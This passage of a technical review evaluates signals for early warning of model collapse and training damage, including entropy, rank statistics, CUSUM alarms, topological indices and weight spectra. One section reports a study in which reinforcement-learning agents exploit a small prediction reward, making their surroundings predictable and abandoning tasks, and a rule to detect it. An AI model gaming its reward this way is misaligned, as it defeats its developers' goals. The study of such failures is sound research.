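Zhang's main experiment used a small transformer and TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. In the five open-loop runs, which had no protection against collapse, the planned share of synthetic text rose in steps of 25 percentage points, from zero to 100% at generation 4. Zhang defined the start of contraction as the point when anchor entropy first fell below half its starting value. If entropy alone was ambiguous, Zhang took the earlier of the onsets given by entropy and drift. Visible collapse began when perplexity first exceeded five times its lowest value so far and never recovered.

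The median onset was generation 4 for contraction (interquartile range 4–6) and generation 6 for visible collapse (interquartile range 6–6). Zhang reports that contraction came first in all five runs, which is hard to reconcile with these quartiles. With five runs, upper quartiles of 6 normally mean that contraction began at generation 6 or later in at least two runs, and that visible collapse began after generation 6 in at most one. So there must be at least one run in which contraction did not come first, unless Zhang calculated the quartiles in an unusual way.

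The median onset of contraction also coincides with the first generation trained entirely on synthetic text. Zhang sampled that text at a temperature of 0.7, which makes likely words even more likely, and excluded the least likely ones. A model that learns to imitate such text will have lower entropy. The signal may therefore reflect the change in training data, which the developer already knew about.

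To test whether contracted models are harder to repair, Zhang took four checkpoints from one of the five runs and trained each on synthetic text mixed with a little real text. The table gives their validation perplexity after this training.

| Checkpoint | 0.5% real, 400 steps | 2% real, 800 steps | 10% real, 1,600 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation 2 | 63.9 | 51.3 | 41.4 |
| Generation 4 | 57.3 | 45.2 | 36.9 |
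| Generation 6 | 92.0 | 53.5 | 37.6 |
| Generation 8 | 123.9 | 61.3 | 38.8 |

The results show no sign that repair became harder during the silent phase, although Zhang concludes that recoverability weakens before the damage becomes visible. Generation 4 recovered better than generation 2 in all three tests, and with the largest budget generation 2 recovered worst of all. With the smallest budget, recovery became clearly worse only from generation 6, the median onset of visible collapse. These results come from a single run, so they are not conclusive.

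### Two GPT-2 runs under the same rule

Zhang repeated the experiment with GPT-2 on Wikipedia text and published the entropy and perplexity of each generation. The table compares the open-loop run with a run in which 10% of the training data was real.

| Generation | Open loop: entropy | Open loop: perplexity | 10% real: entropy | 10% real: perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.48 | 30.9 | 3.48 | 30.9 |
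| 1 | 3.07 | 25.7 | 2.15 | 27.8 |
| 2 | 2.64 | 23.0 | 1.69 | 32.9 |
| 3 | 2.12 | 25.2 | 1.71 | 34.0 |
| 4 | 1.25 | 50.1 | 1.79 | 33.8 |
| 6 | 0.94 | 102.5 | 1.87 | 33.3 |
| 7 | 0.87 | 130.0 | 1.98 | 31.9 |
| 10 | 0.78 | 208.0 | 2.21 | 29.7 |

In the open-loop run, entropy first falls below 1.74, half its starting value, at generation 4. Perplexity is already 50.1 by then, more than double its earlier minimum of 23.0. It passes the threshold for visible collapse, which is five times that minimum, or 115, at generation 7. By Zhang's rules the entropy signal therefore comes three generations before visible collapse, but only because a doubling of perplexity does not count as visible. An alarm set at 1.5 times the lowest perplexity so far would also have gone off at generation 4.

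In the run with 10% real data, entropy falls to 49% of its starting value at generation 2, so the rule predicts a collapse, but none occurs. Perplexity peaks at 34.0, only 22% above its earlier minimum, and ends below its starting value, so the perplexity alarm would not have gone off. Zhang formally describes hidden contraction as entropy below half its starting value while perplexity remains near its own starting value. This run, which recovered, is the only one in the table that meets that description, at generations 2 and 3. The entropy rule may still have detected a weaker model, since a third run, in which a controller limited the synthetic text, ended with a lower perplexity of 21.0.

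A lower threshold avoids the false alarm but gives no earlier warning. At 45% of the starting entropy, the rule flags only the open-loop run, at generation 4. Any threshold high enough to flag that run at generation 3, when its entropy was 61% of the starting value, also flags the run with 10% real data.

Entropy adds information to a single perplexity reading. The open-loop model had almost the same perplexity at generations 1 and 3 (25.7 and 25.2), but its entropy had fallen from 3.07 to 2.12, and the next generation was much worse. This supports Zhang's narrower claim that models with equal perplexity can be in different states. A developer with perplexity readings from every generation, though, would also have seen perplexity start to rise at generation 3.

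Three runs are far too few to estimate how often the rule gives false alarms. Even with no false alarms in 60 healthy runs, the true rate could be as high as about 5% (at 95% confidence). The healthy runs should also not be used to choose the threshold, as in tests of rank statistics on deliberately damaged models, which kept the two separate.

Warning methods can be hard to compare at a matched false-alarm rate. In *Benchmarking Recursive-Collapse Warning Claims Under Matched False-Positive Control*, Mullett (2026) set an acceptable rate of 3% to 7% in advance and tested methods on financial markets and a simulated film recommender. No method achieved a rate in that range on either. Mullett's own detector never raised an alarm, even in the 35,584 recommender cases that collapsed. No test of this kind has yet been done on language models.

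### A controller that monitors entropy

Zhang also used anchor entropy to decide how much synthetic text each new generation should receive. The controller multiplies the planned share by a trust value,

$$\tau_g = \max\!\Big(0.2,\; \min\!\big(1,\,(H_{g-1}/H_0)^2\big)\Big),$$

so a model whose entropy has fallen to 70% of its starting value gets about half the planned share. The table compares the controller with simpler policies on TinyStories.

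| Policy | Average synthetic share | Final perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Open loop | 89% | 189 million |
| Fixed share of 50% | 50% | 13.72 |
| Controller | 27% | 11.91 |
| Controller's trust values in random order | 29% | 11.56 |
| Fixed share of 27% | 27% | 10.94 |

A fixed share with the same average did slightly better than the controller. Zhang replies that the 27% figure came from the controller's record, so a developer could not have known it beforehand. Zhang adds that a constant share suits TinyStories because the risk there is always high, and that a controller would do better where the reliability of the data changes.

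The reply is fair, but the experiment does not include such a changing environment. The shuffled trust values weaken the case for monitoring more. Shuffling breaks the link between a model's entropy and the data it receives next, yet it gave a similar average perplexity to the controller, though with more variation between runs (a spread of 1.13, against 0.10 for the controller). Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from using less synthetic text. Even the fixed share of 50%, which requires no monitoring, prevented collapse in every run.

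### Whether entropy can give early warning

Truong and Truong (2025), in *Entropy Collapse*, argue that monitoring entropy cannot give advance notice, because the collapse is abrupt. They represent a model by the probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_N$ of its $N$ possible outputs. Sampling at temperature $T$ changes these to $q_1, \dots, q_N$. The next generation learns the $q_i$ exactly, apart from a share $\beta$ of fresh data:

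$$p_i^{\text{next}} = (1-\beta)\,q_i + \frac{\beta}{N}, \qquad q_i \propto p_i^{1/T}.$$

The first term sharpens the distribution when $T$ is below one, and the second pulls it back towards an even distribution. Near the even distribution, each generation multiplies small deviations by $(1-\beta)/T$. They die out if this factor is below one, which requires $\beta > 1 - T$. At a temperature of 0.7, this means more than 30% of the data must be fresh.

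With 50 outputs and $\beta = 0.003$, a system on the safe side of this threshold settles at the maximum entropy of 3.91 nats. Just past the threshold, entropy falls to 1.18 nats. Every safe system settles at the same entropy, so entropy cannot be used to tell how close a system is to the threshold. Moving the system slightly back across the threshold does not undo the collapse. In experiments, entropy fell by a similar 2.92 nats in a two-layer transformer with a 50-token vocabulary, although the threshold was about 15% higher than predicted.

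The result depends on the strong assumptions that the set of outputs is finite, refitting introduces no error, and the fresh data are spread evenly over all outputs. Real text is very uneven, so the "healthy" state in this theory corresponds to a model that writes random words. The feedback must also follow a power law or a similarly convex rule. With linear feedback, the same theory predicts a gradual, reversible transition that could still have warning signs.

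Truong and Truong's claim that recovery times stay finite right up to the threshold is also doubtful. The factor $(1-\beta)/T$ approaches one there, so small disturbances should take longer and longer to fade. With $\beta = 0.05$, a disturbance halves in about 14 generations at $T = 1$ and in about 66 at $T = 0.96$. Such slowing is a standard warning sign, but it may have little practical value here because a larger disturbance can already cause collapse just below the threshold.

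The theory addresses a different question from Zhang's. It concerns whether a stable system shows signs of approaching the threshold, but an open-loop run at a temperature of 0.7 with no fresh data has already crossed it. The same equation predicts that entropy then falls with every generation. Suppose real text contains three words with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the first model has learned these probabilities exactly.

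| Generation | Entropy (nats) | Perplexity on real text |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 0.58 | 2.8 |
| 3 | 0.39 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 0.21 | 5.3 |
| 5 | 0.08 | 10.2 |
| 6 | 0.02 | 26.9 |

Entropy does react before perplexity, falling by 15% in one generation while perplexity rises by less than 3%. Perplexity is at its minimum when the model matches the real distribution, and it changes little near that point. This is a good reason to monitor entropy. But Zhang's rules would place contraction at generation 3 and visible collapse at generation 6, a lead of three generations in a system with no hidden state. The length of the lead depends heavily on the thresholds chosen.

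### Geometry over the generations

*SIGMA* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2026; not the team that measured attention sinks) tracks the geometry of a model's answers through 50 generations of retraining. A separate, frozen encoder converts the answers to a fixed set of prompts into vectors, so the method measures the variety of the output and needs no access to the model's activations. The main statistic is the log-determinant of $MM^\top$, where the columns of $M$ are the answer vectors. It is the sum of the logarithms of the matrix's eigenvalues, and it falls when the answers stop varying along some directions.

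This statistic fell by 151 when every generation restarted from the original model, and by 1,537 when each generation continued from the weights of the last. A fall of 1,537 across 384 dimensions means that the typical eigenvalue shrank to about 2% of its starting size. In the same run, a more cautious statistic, which allows for answers outside the sample, ended only 2.4 below its starting value. *SIGMA* interprets such a gap as a sign of early collapse, but the gap was still present at generation 50, so it does not show how far the collapse has progressed.

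Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence about the model's own activations in *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*. They retrained Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B for five generations on purely synthetic text, and trained matching control models on the same amount of real text. To detect internal change, they used sparse autoencoders, networks that rebuild an activation vector from a few entries in a large learned dictionary of directions. Relative to the controls, an autoencoder trained on the original model rebuilt activations less accurately with each synthetic generation. In Gemma, the early layer they examined hardly changed, and the late layer changed most.

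This is evidence that the activations moved, not that they collapsed. Suppose activations have a variance of 9 along one axis and 1 along another, and a dictionary contains only the first direction. It captures 90% of the variance. If the two variances swap, it captures only 10% until it is retrained, which restores the 90%. The effective rank of the covariance stays the same throughout. Gupte and colleagues found a similar recovery when they fine-tuned the autoencoders on each new generation. In Pythia, classifiers that could use only one to five dictionary entries still did worse than in the control, but classifiers that used all the entries did about as well as in the control, because the information was still there but spread over more entries.

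Perplexity on real text rose over the same generations, so the internal change did not clearly come first. By the fifth generation, perplexity was 2.13 times the control's in Pythia and 1.46 times in Gemma. Perplexity in the Pythia control also rose, from 23.2 to about 30, before levelling off. Without the controls, some of the effect of ordinary further training would have looked like an effect of synthetic text. Each sequence of models used only one training seed, so the size of these differences is uncertain.

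## Fine-tuning damaged on purpose: a test of rank statistics as alarms

In the retraining experiments, damage built up over generations and its exact start was unknown, so it is hard to judge how quickly a signal responded. Wang instead damaged a small language model on purpose, at a known step, and compared rank statistics with held-out loss as alarms for the damage. The study, a single-author workshop paper, used Qwen3-0.6B, an open model with 600 million parameters, 28 layers and 1,024 coordinates per token vector.

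### Rank in the untouched model

Wang first measured the released model before any further training.

| Layer | Token vectors | Share of leading direction | Covariance effective rank | RankMe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | Unchanged | 99.5% | 1.06 | 120 |
| 14 | Scaled to equal length | 5.8% | 309 | 718 |
| Last | Unchanged | 13.4% | 193 | 771 |
| Last | Scaled to equal length | 13.1% | 192 | 765 |

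At layer 14, massive activations put 99.5% of the variance in one direction. With that share fixed, the covariance effective rank can only range from about 1.03, if the remaining variance lies along one other direction, to 1.07, if it is spread evenly over all 1,023 others. Even a complete collapse of the remaining space would lower the statistic by only a few hundredths. RankMe uses the square roots of the variances, which gives it a much wider range. For the same share, its centred variant can lie anywhere between about 1.3 and 227, and Wang measured 121.

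Scaling every token vector to the same length removes most of this dominance. The scaling changes little in the last layer, because Qwen3 has already normalised those vectors. Without it, an auditor would diagnose an almost total collapse at layer 14 of a model that works normally. Wang used scaled vectors from the last layer in the tests that follow.

### Eight examples, repeated

For a healthy reference, Wang fine-tuned the model for 1,000 steps on Dolly, a public collection of about 15,000 instructions with answers. A second version cycled through only eight of these examples. A third used 15 times the normal learning rate and no warm-up, and a fourth used only one category of question. Wang trained each version with three random seeds and measured them all on the same 256 held-out Dolly texts.

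Wang looked only at the loss when choosing the excessive learning rate, and settled on 15 times the normal rate to allow a reasonable chance of a useful alarm. At eight times the normal rate the model recovered, and at 25 times it broke down within 25 steps, too quickly for any alarm to be useful.

| Training | Held-out loss | Centred RankMe | Covariance effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 2.53 | 813 | 175 |
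| Eight repeated examples | 4.43 | 878 | 329 |
| Excessive learning rate | 3.15 | lower than healthy | 183 |
| One category of question | 2.59 | 816 | 179 |

Fine-tuning on repeated examples raised the loss by 75%, which multiplied the perplexity by almost seven. Yet the effective rank nearly doubled, and centred RankMe rose by 13.5 times the combined spread between seeds. With the excessive learning rate, centred RankMe fell by 3.6 times that spread, while the effective rank rose slightly, within the noise. Fine-tuning on a single category of question raised the loss by only 2%, which Wang does not count as damage.

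### Dispersion as a form of damage

Wang calls the change in the repeated-example runs "dispersion". The variance along the leading direction fell from 84.8 to 74.5 while the total variance rose from 650 to 820, so the leading direction's share dropped from 13% to 9% and the weaker directions gained variance. The covariance matrix kept its full numerical rank throughout, which rules out a numerical failure.

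The rise in total variance also says something about the angles between tokens. After scaling, every token vector has a squared length of $d = 1{,}024$, and this length divides between the average vector and the variation around it. If $T$ is the total variance, the mean cosine similarity is therefore

$$\hat{A} = 1 - \frac{T}{d}.$$

It fell from 0.37 to 0.20. The token vectors became less alike as the model became worse, which is the reverse of rank collapse.

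Rank statistics count directions regardless of what varies along them. Suppose useful information varies along one direction with a variance of 9, and nine other directions are unused. The covariance effective rank is 1. Random noise with a variance of 1 in all ten directions raises it to 5.7 without adding information. Wang does not claim that this happened in Qwen3, and the experiment shows that the variance moved but not why. Testing whether simple classifiers can still recover a text's content from the dispersed vectors would help to show whether it did.

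### Why a one-sided alarm fails

Garrido and colleagues' results on image models suggest an alarm that goes off when rank falls. That alarm would not have gone off in any of the three repeated-example runs, and a developer choosing the checkpoint with the highest rank would have picked one of the worst models. An alarm for rising rank would have detected those runs but missed the ones with the excessive learning rate. A better threshold cannot solve this, because each alarm responds to change in only one direction.

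The direction of change is even harder to predict because it can depend on whether RankMe is centred. In a second set of runs, 600 steps at the excessive learning rate lowered centred RankMe for all three seeds, by 4.7 to 16.4. The original RankMe rose for two seeds, by 14.4 and 10.5, and fell by 1.5 for the third. Two developers reporting "RankMe" for the same checkpoint could therefore have drawn opposite conclusions if only one of them used the centred version.

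Mean cosine similarity was the only statistic Wang tracked that moved in the same direction in every damaged or narrowed version. But it fell almost as much with one category of question, where the loss hardly changed, as with the excessive learning rate (7.5 and 7.8 times the combined spread). A developer could not have used the size of the fall, measured this way, to tell damage from ordinary adaptation.

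### Runs with a shared healthy start

To time an alarm, Wang needed models that were healthy up to a known step. Wang first trained a model normally for 300 steps with each of three seeds, then copied each checkpoint, including the optimiser state, and continued training from it for another 600 steps in four ways: normally, with the excessive learning rate, with eight repeated examples, or on GSM8K's mathematics problems at eight times the normal learning rate. Wang took measurements every ten steps and had fixed the procedure before inspecting any damaged run.

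The alarm used a cumulative sum test, a standard method from 1954 for detecting a change in a series. Let $z_t$ be the latest reading minus the healthy average, divided by the healthy standard deviation. The test keeps a running total,

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + z_t - 0.5),$$

and raises an alarm when $S_t$ exceeds a threshold. A steady reading one standard deviation too high adds 0.5 each time and brings the total to 5 after ten measurements, while the effect of a single high reading soon fades. The test can therefore detect a small but persistent shift. A second total, with $-z_t$ in place of $z_t$, detects falls.

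Wang applied both totals to five statistics, which makes ten tests, and counted the first alarm from any of them. Three of the statistics were centred RankMe, covariance effective rank and mean cosine similarity. The fourth was the number of directions that hold 95% of the variance. The fifth, the anisotropy deficit, measures how uneven the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ are:

$$\Delta H = \frac{d}{2}\ln\frac{T}{d} - \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{d} \ln \lambda_i.$$

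It is zero when every direction has the same variance and positive otherwise.

For each seed, the averages, standard deviations and thresholds came only from the healthy runs of the other two seeds, so no run influenced its own threshold. Held-out loss had a separate alarm, set three standard deviations above its average in those healthy runs.

| Training after step 300 | Rank alarm, steps later | Loss alarm, steps later | Lead of rank alarm for each seed |
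|---|---|---|---|
| Excessive learning rate | 10–20 | 10 | 0, −10, −10 |
| Eight repeated examples | 20–30 | 20–30 | +10, −10, 0 |
| Mathematics | 20–60 | 10 | −10, −20, −50 |
| Healthy | 60, 460, 450 | none | false alarms |

The combined rank alarm detected all nine damaged runs within 60 steps. It fired before the loss alarm in one run, at the same measurement in two, and later in six. In the run where it fired first, it led by ten steps, the shortest lead the measurements could show. Held-out loss is a sensitive measure here because it is averaged over about 31,000 tokens. It varied by only about 0.01 nats in healthy runs, so a rise of roughly 0.03 nats was enough to trigger the loss alarm.

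The rank alarm also went off in all three healthy runs. Healthy seeds differ from one another by more than a single run fluctuates, and such an offset adds to the cumulative sum at every measurement, just as a persistent change would. Centred RankMe was 814.2 for one seed and about 813 for the other two, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Each reading from the first seed was about 2.4 standard deviations too high and added 1.9 to the total. After six measurements the total would be about 11, close to the lowest thresholds of around 12, and the false alarm for this seed came at step 60.

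Wang then tried subtracting each run's value at step 300. This removed one false alarm, but the other two healthy runs still triggered alarms, at 140 and 240 steps, and the rank alarm no longer came first in any damaged run. Wang made this change after seeing the first results, so its results deserve less weight than those of the planned test.

Two healthy runs are too few to calibrate ten tests. To keep the chance of any false alarm below 5%, Wang aimed for at most 0.5% per test, but with two runs the observed false-alarm rate can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. In a simulation with 12 unrelated signals, thresholds that gave no false alarms on two calibration runs gave at least one false alarm on 98.5% of new healthy runs.

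### Diagnosis from the direction of change

Rank statistics may still help a developer who already knows from the loss that something is wrong. The repeated examples triggered the alarm for rising centred RankMe within 30 steps and never triggered the alarm for falling RankMe. The excessive learning rate triggered the alarm for falling RankMe first.

The mathematics runs are harder to interpret. The falling alarm went off within 30 steps in two of the three runs, but the rising alarm went off later in all three, between steps 120 and 380. By the end, centred RankMe was three to four points above its value at step 300. An auditor with only the final checkpoints would have seen a small rise and concluded that these runs resembled the repeated-example runs.

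Whether the mathematics runs were damaged is also debatable. Loss on unseen GSM8K problems fell from 1.40 to 1.10, while loss on the Dolly texts rose from 2.58 to 2.98. The training did what its developer would have wanted but somewhat weakened earlier abilities. An alarm can signal that decline, but someone still has to decide whether the improvement in mathematics justifies it.

All of these results come from one small model and three seeds, with held-out loss as a proxy for ability. Rank rose strongly with only one kind of damage, training on eight examples, which few developers would do by accident. Still, one counterexample that holds across seeds is enough to refute the assumption that rank always falls as a model gets worse. We don't know how common dispersion is in larger models or with milder mistakes.

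### Falling and unchanged rank in other post-training studies

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Collapse in Sequential Post-Training of Large Language Models*, report the conventional direction, in which effective rank falls as a model becomes less able to learn new tasks. They fine-tuned models in several stages and, after each stage, measured how well the model learned a further task with a small training budget. In one sequence of general instructions, mathematics, code and safety training, the effective rank fell from 0.74 to 0.58 of its maximum. The score on the task just trained rose from 54.2 to 70.1, while the score on the further task fell from 71.0 to 60.7.

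This would make rank a sign of a reduced ability to learn that does not show up in current test scores. However, rank and later learning both declined as stages accumulated, so the number of stages would have predicted later learning about as well. The ranks are also surprisingly high, given that the same statistic never exceeded 0.30 of its maximum in Wang's healthy model, even with scaled vectors. Different models or sampling may explain the gap, but a single threshold would not work for both.

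Rank can also fall without an evident loss of information. *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?* (2026) compares three Qwen models before and after post-training. It feeds them sequences from a random process with hidden states and trains simple classifiers, called probes, to recover what the model has inferred about those states. Effective rank in the later half of the network fell by 12% to 19%, but the probes' $R^2$ (the share of variation explained) changed by at most 0.05. These models would have triggered a false alarm, as would the successful robot controllers with low variance in the JEPA Policy audit.

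Rank computed from the weights can miss damage entirely. Altaf (2026), in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, added random changes to a model's weights, equal in size to those from real post-training. Accuracy on GSM8K fell from 60% to 5%, yet the effective rank of the weight matrices hardly moved. A change to a matrix shifts each singular value by at most the largest singular value of the change. A small change therefore leaves the large singular values almost the same, even if it ruins the model.

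Altaf also measured the rank of the fine-tuning updates, and the result depended on the formula. By one measure, the update from instruction tuning had 97% of full rank, close to the 99.6% for pure noise. But its stable rank, which gives most weight to the strongest direction, was 4.5 times lower than that of noise. The most concentrated updates came from training on text with its words in random order, so concentration did not indicate useful learning.

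### The topological Collapse Index

Kalinowski (2026), in *Monitoring Neural Training with Topology*, reports much earlier warnings from a different kind of geometry. The method treats each text's vector as a point and links it to its nearest neighbours. The resulting network has separate pieces, loops and enclosed voids, and the method tracks how they change from one epoch (a full pass through the training data) to the next. The Collapse Index is a weighted sum:

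$$\text{CI} = 0.4\,F + 0.3\,\chi + 0.15\,B + 0.05\,(\Delta\beta_0 + \Delta\beta_1 + \Delta\beta_2).$$

The fragility $F$ is high when the loops lie close to links that have just changed. $\chi$ is the share of key elements in the network that have been replaced, $B$ is the share of the calculation that needs repeating, and the last three terms are the losses of pieces, loops and voids. Kalinowski chose the weights by intuition.

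In the language-model test, Kalinowski fine-tuned three small encoders for 30 epochs to judge how similar two sentences are. He compared the index at each epoch with performance some epochs later, and took the delay with the strongest correlation as the lead. The longest average lead was 5.6 epochs, in layer 6 of sbert-base, where the correlation averaged −0.58. In bert-base, the average correlation was positive in every layer, between 0.31 and 0.59, so a higher index went with better performance later.

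A lead calculated this way is weak evidence that the index gives early warning. The search for the best delay considered only those in which the index came first, so it would find a lead even in random data. The reported leads never exceed six epochs. If the search covered delays of one to six, a random choice would average 3.5 epochs, more than the 2.7 to 3.2 reported for bert-base. Two series that both drift steadily can also correlate at almost any delay. Kalinowski also standardised each component within its run. If this used the average over all 30 epochs, the early values depended on later ones that a developer would not yet have had.

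Kalinowski also compared the index with IsoScore, a measure of how evenly variance spreads over the available directions, and found that the index reacted about 1.4 epochs earlier. IsoScore tended to rise as performance fell, which Kalinowski interprets as a sign of dimensional collapse. But the paper defines a higher IsoScore as more evenly spread variance. Unless the analysis reversed the score's sign, the rise looks more like the dispersion in Wang's repeated-example runs.

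The paper sets no index threshold for stopping training and does not count false alarms on healthy runs, so its lead times cannot be compared directly with Wang's.

### A frozen rule in reinforcement learning

Yu Wang, who did not write the rank study, reports a stricter test with longer warnings in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026). Wang trained Qwen3 models to complete household tasks in a text-based simulation. The models received a large reward for success and a small extra reward for correctly predicting what they would observe next.

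The training method, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), lets the model attempt a task several times and compares the rewards $R_i$ within the group:

$$\text{advantage}_i = \frac{R_i - \bar{R}}{\sigma_R}.$$

If every attempt fails, the attempts differ only in the small prediction reward and a minor penalty for invalid actions. Dividing by the standard deviation $\sigma_R$ magnifies these differences, so rewards of 0.01 and 0.03 give the same advantages as rewards of 1 and 3. The model then learns to make its surroundings predictable instead of completing tasks. In the household simulation, runs with this reward and no countermeasure ended with perfect predictions and a success rate near zero. One collapsed model mostly repeated the same action until time ran out.

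Yu Wang looked for warning signs in four collapsed runs and chose a rule before scoring other runs. The rule raises an alarm once output entropy has declined, prediction accuracy has reached 95%, and the average attempt has lasted at least 95% of the time limit. In three further runs that collapsed, the alarm came 73, 53 and 13 training steps before the success rate settled at or below 6.5%. It also went off in one of 11 runs that remained healthy, and a later evaluation suggested that the model from that run had underperformed.

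This is better evidence than a lead chosen after the fact, but the sample is small. With one false alarm in 11, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 40%. Two of the healthy runs had also influenced the rule's design, and several runs that collapsed after the evaluation date were never scored. The rule cannot detect at least two collapses of another kind, in a larger model, because the attempts did not run to the time limit.

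The rule uses no hidden vectors. Two of its three conditions, near-perfect prediction of observations and failure to finish tasks, describe the model's behavior. Entropy alone would have raised false alarms. In one healthy run, it fell to 0.04 just before the success rate jumped from 28% to 59%. In runs that collapsed, entropy rose again afterward, to between 0.39 and 0.52 depending on model size, so an auditor who measured only the final model's entropy could have missed the failure.

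### Output entropy after supervised fine-tuning

Low entropy can also occur in a model that scores better now but learns worse later. In *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, Aphale and Liu (2026) fine-tuned two programming models on worked solutions for different lengths of time, then gave each version the same reinforcement learning. They measured the entropy of the model's first prediction after each prompt. In the table, pass@1 is the chance that one sampled program is correct, and pass@10 is the chance that at least one of ten is correct.

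| Model and epochs of fine-tuning | Entropy (nats) | pass@1 before reinforcement learning | Best pass@10 during it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, 1.0 | 0.227 | 15.1% | 80.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, 5.8 | 0.120 | 18.7% | 48.1% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, 1.0 | 0.399 | 35.1% | 86.1% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, 5.8 | 0.185 | 41.3% | 88.8% |

In Qwen, longer fine-tuning lowered entropy and improved pass@1, but made the later reinforcement learning much less successful. The gap in pass@10 after reinforcement learning was smaller, 59.7% against 55.3%, when measured with 128 samples per problem instead of 20. In DeepSeek, entropy fell by a larger proportion without visible harm.

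Aphale and Liu explain the difference by the model's chance of success. GRPO learns nothing from a group in which all attempts get the same reward. With eight attempts and a success probability of $p$, this happens with probability

$$(1-p)^8 + p^8.$$

For DeepSeek's starting values, the formula gives about 3% or less. The success rate of the Qwen model fine-tuned for 5.8 epochs fell to $p = 0.02$ during training, and at that rate 85% of groups carry no signal. The formula explains why the model then stopped improving, but not why its success rate fell. The model started with a higher success rate than the version fine-tuned for one epoch, and therefore had fewer wasted groups at that point. Aphale and Liu attribute the fall to the loss of variety in its answers.

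Their proposed alarm goes off if entropy is below 0.18 nats before reinforcement learning. They derived this threshold from the Qwen runs and warn that it may not suit other models. On Qwen, the alarm goes off for the version fine-tuned for 1.9 epochs, which they recommend as the best starting point. On DeepSeek, no version's average entropy is below the threshold, but the spread they report at 5.8 epochs implies that at least one of the three seeds fell below it without harm. On Qwen, pass@1 predicted the outcome slightly better than entropy did, but with the opposite sign (rank correlations of −0.75 and 0.69).

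Aphale and Liu raised entropy artificially by retraining the 5.8-epoch version with label smoothing, which moves some probability to every word in the vocabulary. Pass@1 rose to 60.0%, but the best pass@10 during reinforcement learning was 21.4%, the lowest in the study. Higher entropy accompanied a worse result here, as higher rank did in Wang's repeated-example runs.

### What could account for the different leads

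As with *Silent Collapse*, the length of a warning depends heavily on the threshold for visible damage. Wang's mathematics runs show this because they have two loss thresholds. The rank alarm came 10 to 50 steps after the more sensitive one, a rise of about 0.03 nats. It would have come more than 100 steps before the other, a rise of 0.30 nats, which the runs took 190 to 220 steps to reach and which Wang had used to decide whether the damage was severe enough to study. Yu Wang waits for the success rate to settle near zero, which leaves much more time for an early warning than Wang's loss alarm does.

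Most of Wang's damaged runs crossed the sensitive loss threshold at the first measurement after the change, so no signal could have come first. The reinforcement-learning agents, by contrast, drifted towards predictable behaviour over dozens of steps. Damaging a language model gradually, for example with a training set that slowly fills with duplicates, would be a fairer test of whether geometry can change before loss does.

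The studies also differ in what they predict. Held-out loss measures how well a model predicts text now, so it is hard to find a better indicator of a rise in that loss. Aphale and Liu, like Liu and colleagues, ask how well a model will learn in its next stage of training, which current loss and accuracy may not show. An internal statistic could be useful for that even if it never detects present damage first, but it would have to predict better than a count of the epochs or stages already completed.

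Finally, a narrow rule is easier to calibrate than a broad one. The reinforcement-learning rule requires three conditions, all taken from one known type of failure, so few healthy runs satisfy it, but it misses other failures. Wang's monitor raised an alarm when any of five statistics rose or fell. It could therefore detect both dispersion and falling rank, but an ordinary difference between two healthy seeds was also enough to set it off.

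## Auditing a model from its internals without behavioural tests

For the alarms, Wang had healthy runs of the same model for comparison, readings every ten steps, and knowledge of when the damage began. An outside auditor may lack these advantages, and how much they can conclude from internal statistics depends on how many they have.

| Task | Access needed | Source of the normal range |
|---|---|---|
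| Monitoring one training run | Checkpoints saved at intervals | Earlier readings from the run, and past runs of the same design |
| Comparing a model with its known predecessor | Weights of both models | The predecessor |
| Judging an unfamiliar checkpoint alone | Weights of one model | Other models |

Monitoring a training run is easier than comparing a model with its predecessor or auditing an unfamiliar checkpoint, because the model's design stays the same throughout. In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, the phases of rising and falling rank changed little when the researchers varied the dataset, number of samples or text length. Rank fell twice in those healthy models, so a developer still has to know how it normally changes during a run. A model and its predecessor also share an architecture and usually a tokenizer, so most of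 the difference between them comes from the later training. An auditor with an unfamiliar checkpoint has to compare it with other models, and differences in design can easily have a larger effect than damage.

### Whether held-out loss is a behavioural test

Held-out loss is a borderline case of a behavioural test. It measures behaviour in the sense that it depends only on the model's output probabilities, so two models with different internals but the same probabilities have the same loss. However, it requires no tasks, graders or generated text.

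Only weight statistics can be computed without running the model. Activation statistics require running it on text, and the same run gives the predictions needed to compute the loss, so excluding the loss would save an auditor almost no computation. The auditor would also give up the measure that reacted before the rank alarm in six of Wang's nine damaged runs.

For an unfamiliar checkpoint, however, the auditor must find text that the model has not trained on, and must account for tokenizer differences when comparing models. Suppose one model has a loss of 3.0 nats per token and averages 4.5 characters per token, while another has a loss of 2.7 and averages 3.6. The second has the lower loss per token but predicts the text less well, because its loss per character is higher (0.75 nats against 0.67). Loss on ordinary text also does not measure how a model responds to dangerous requests, so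 the auditor must test its answers to find that out.

### Model quality from weight spectra

The best-known attempt to judge models without any data is by Martin, Peng and Mahoney (2020), in *Predicting trends in the quality of state-of-the-art neural networks*. For each weight matrix $W$ with $N$ rows, they computed the eigenvalues of $W^\top W/N$ and fitted the upper part of their distribution to a power law:

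$$\rho(\lambda) \propto \lambda^{-\alpha}, \qquad \lambda_{\min} \le \lambda \le \lambda_{\max}.$$

If $\alpha = 2$, the density falls to a quarter each time $\lambda$ doubles, and if $\alpha = 4$ it falls to a sixteenth. A small exponent therefore means a heavy tail, with relatively many large eigenvalues. According to the theory behind the method, called heavy-tailed self-regularisation, training builds correlations into the weights and these produce heavy tails, so better models should have smaller exponents. To score a whole network of $L$ matrices, Martin and colleagues weighted each exponent by the size of its matrix:

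$$\hat\alpha = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \alpha_\ell \log \lambda_{\max,\ell}.$$

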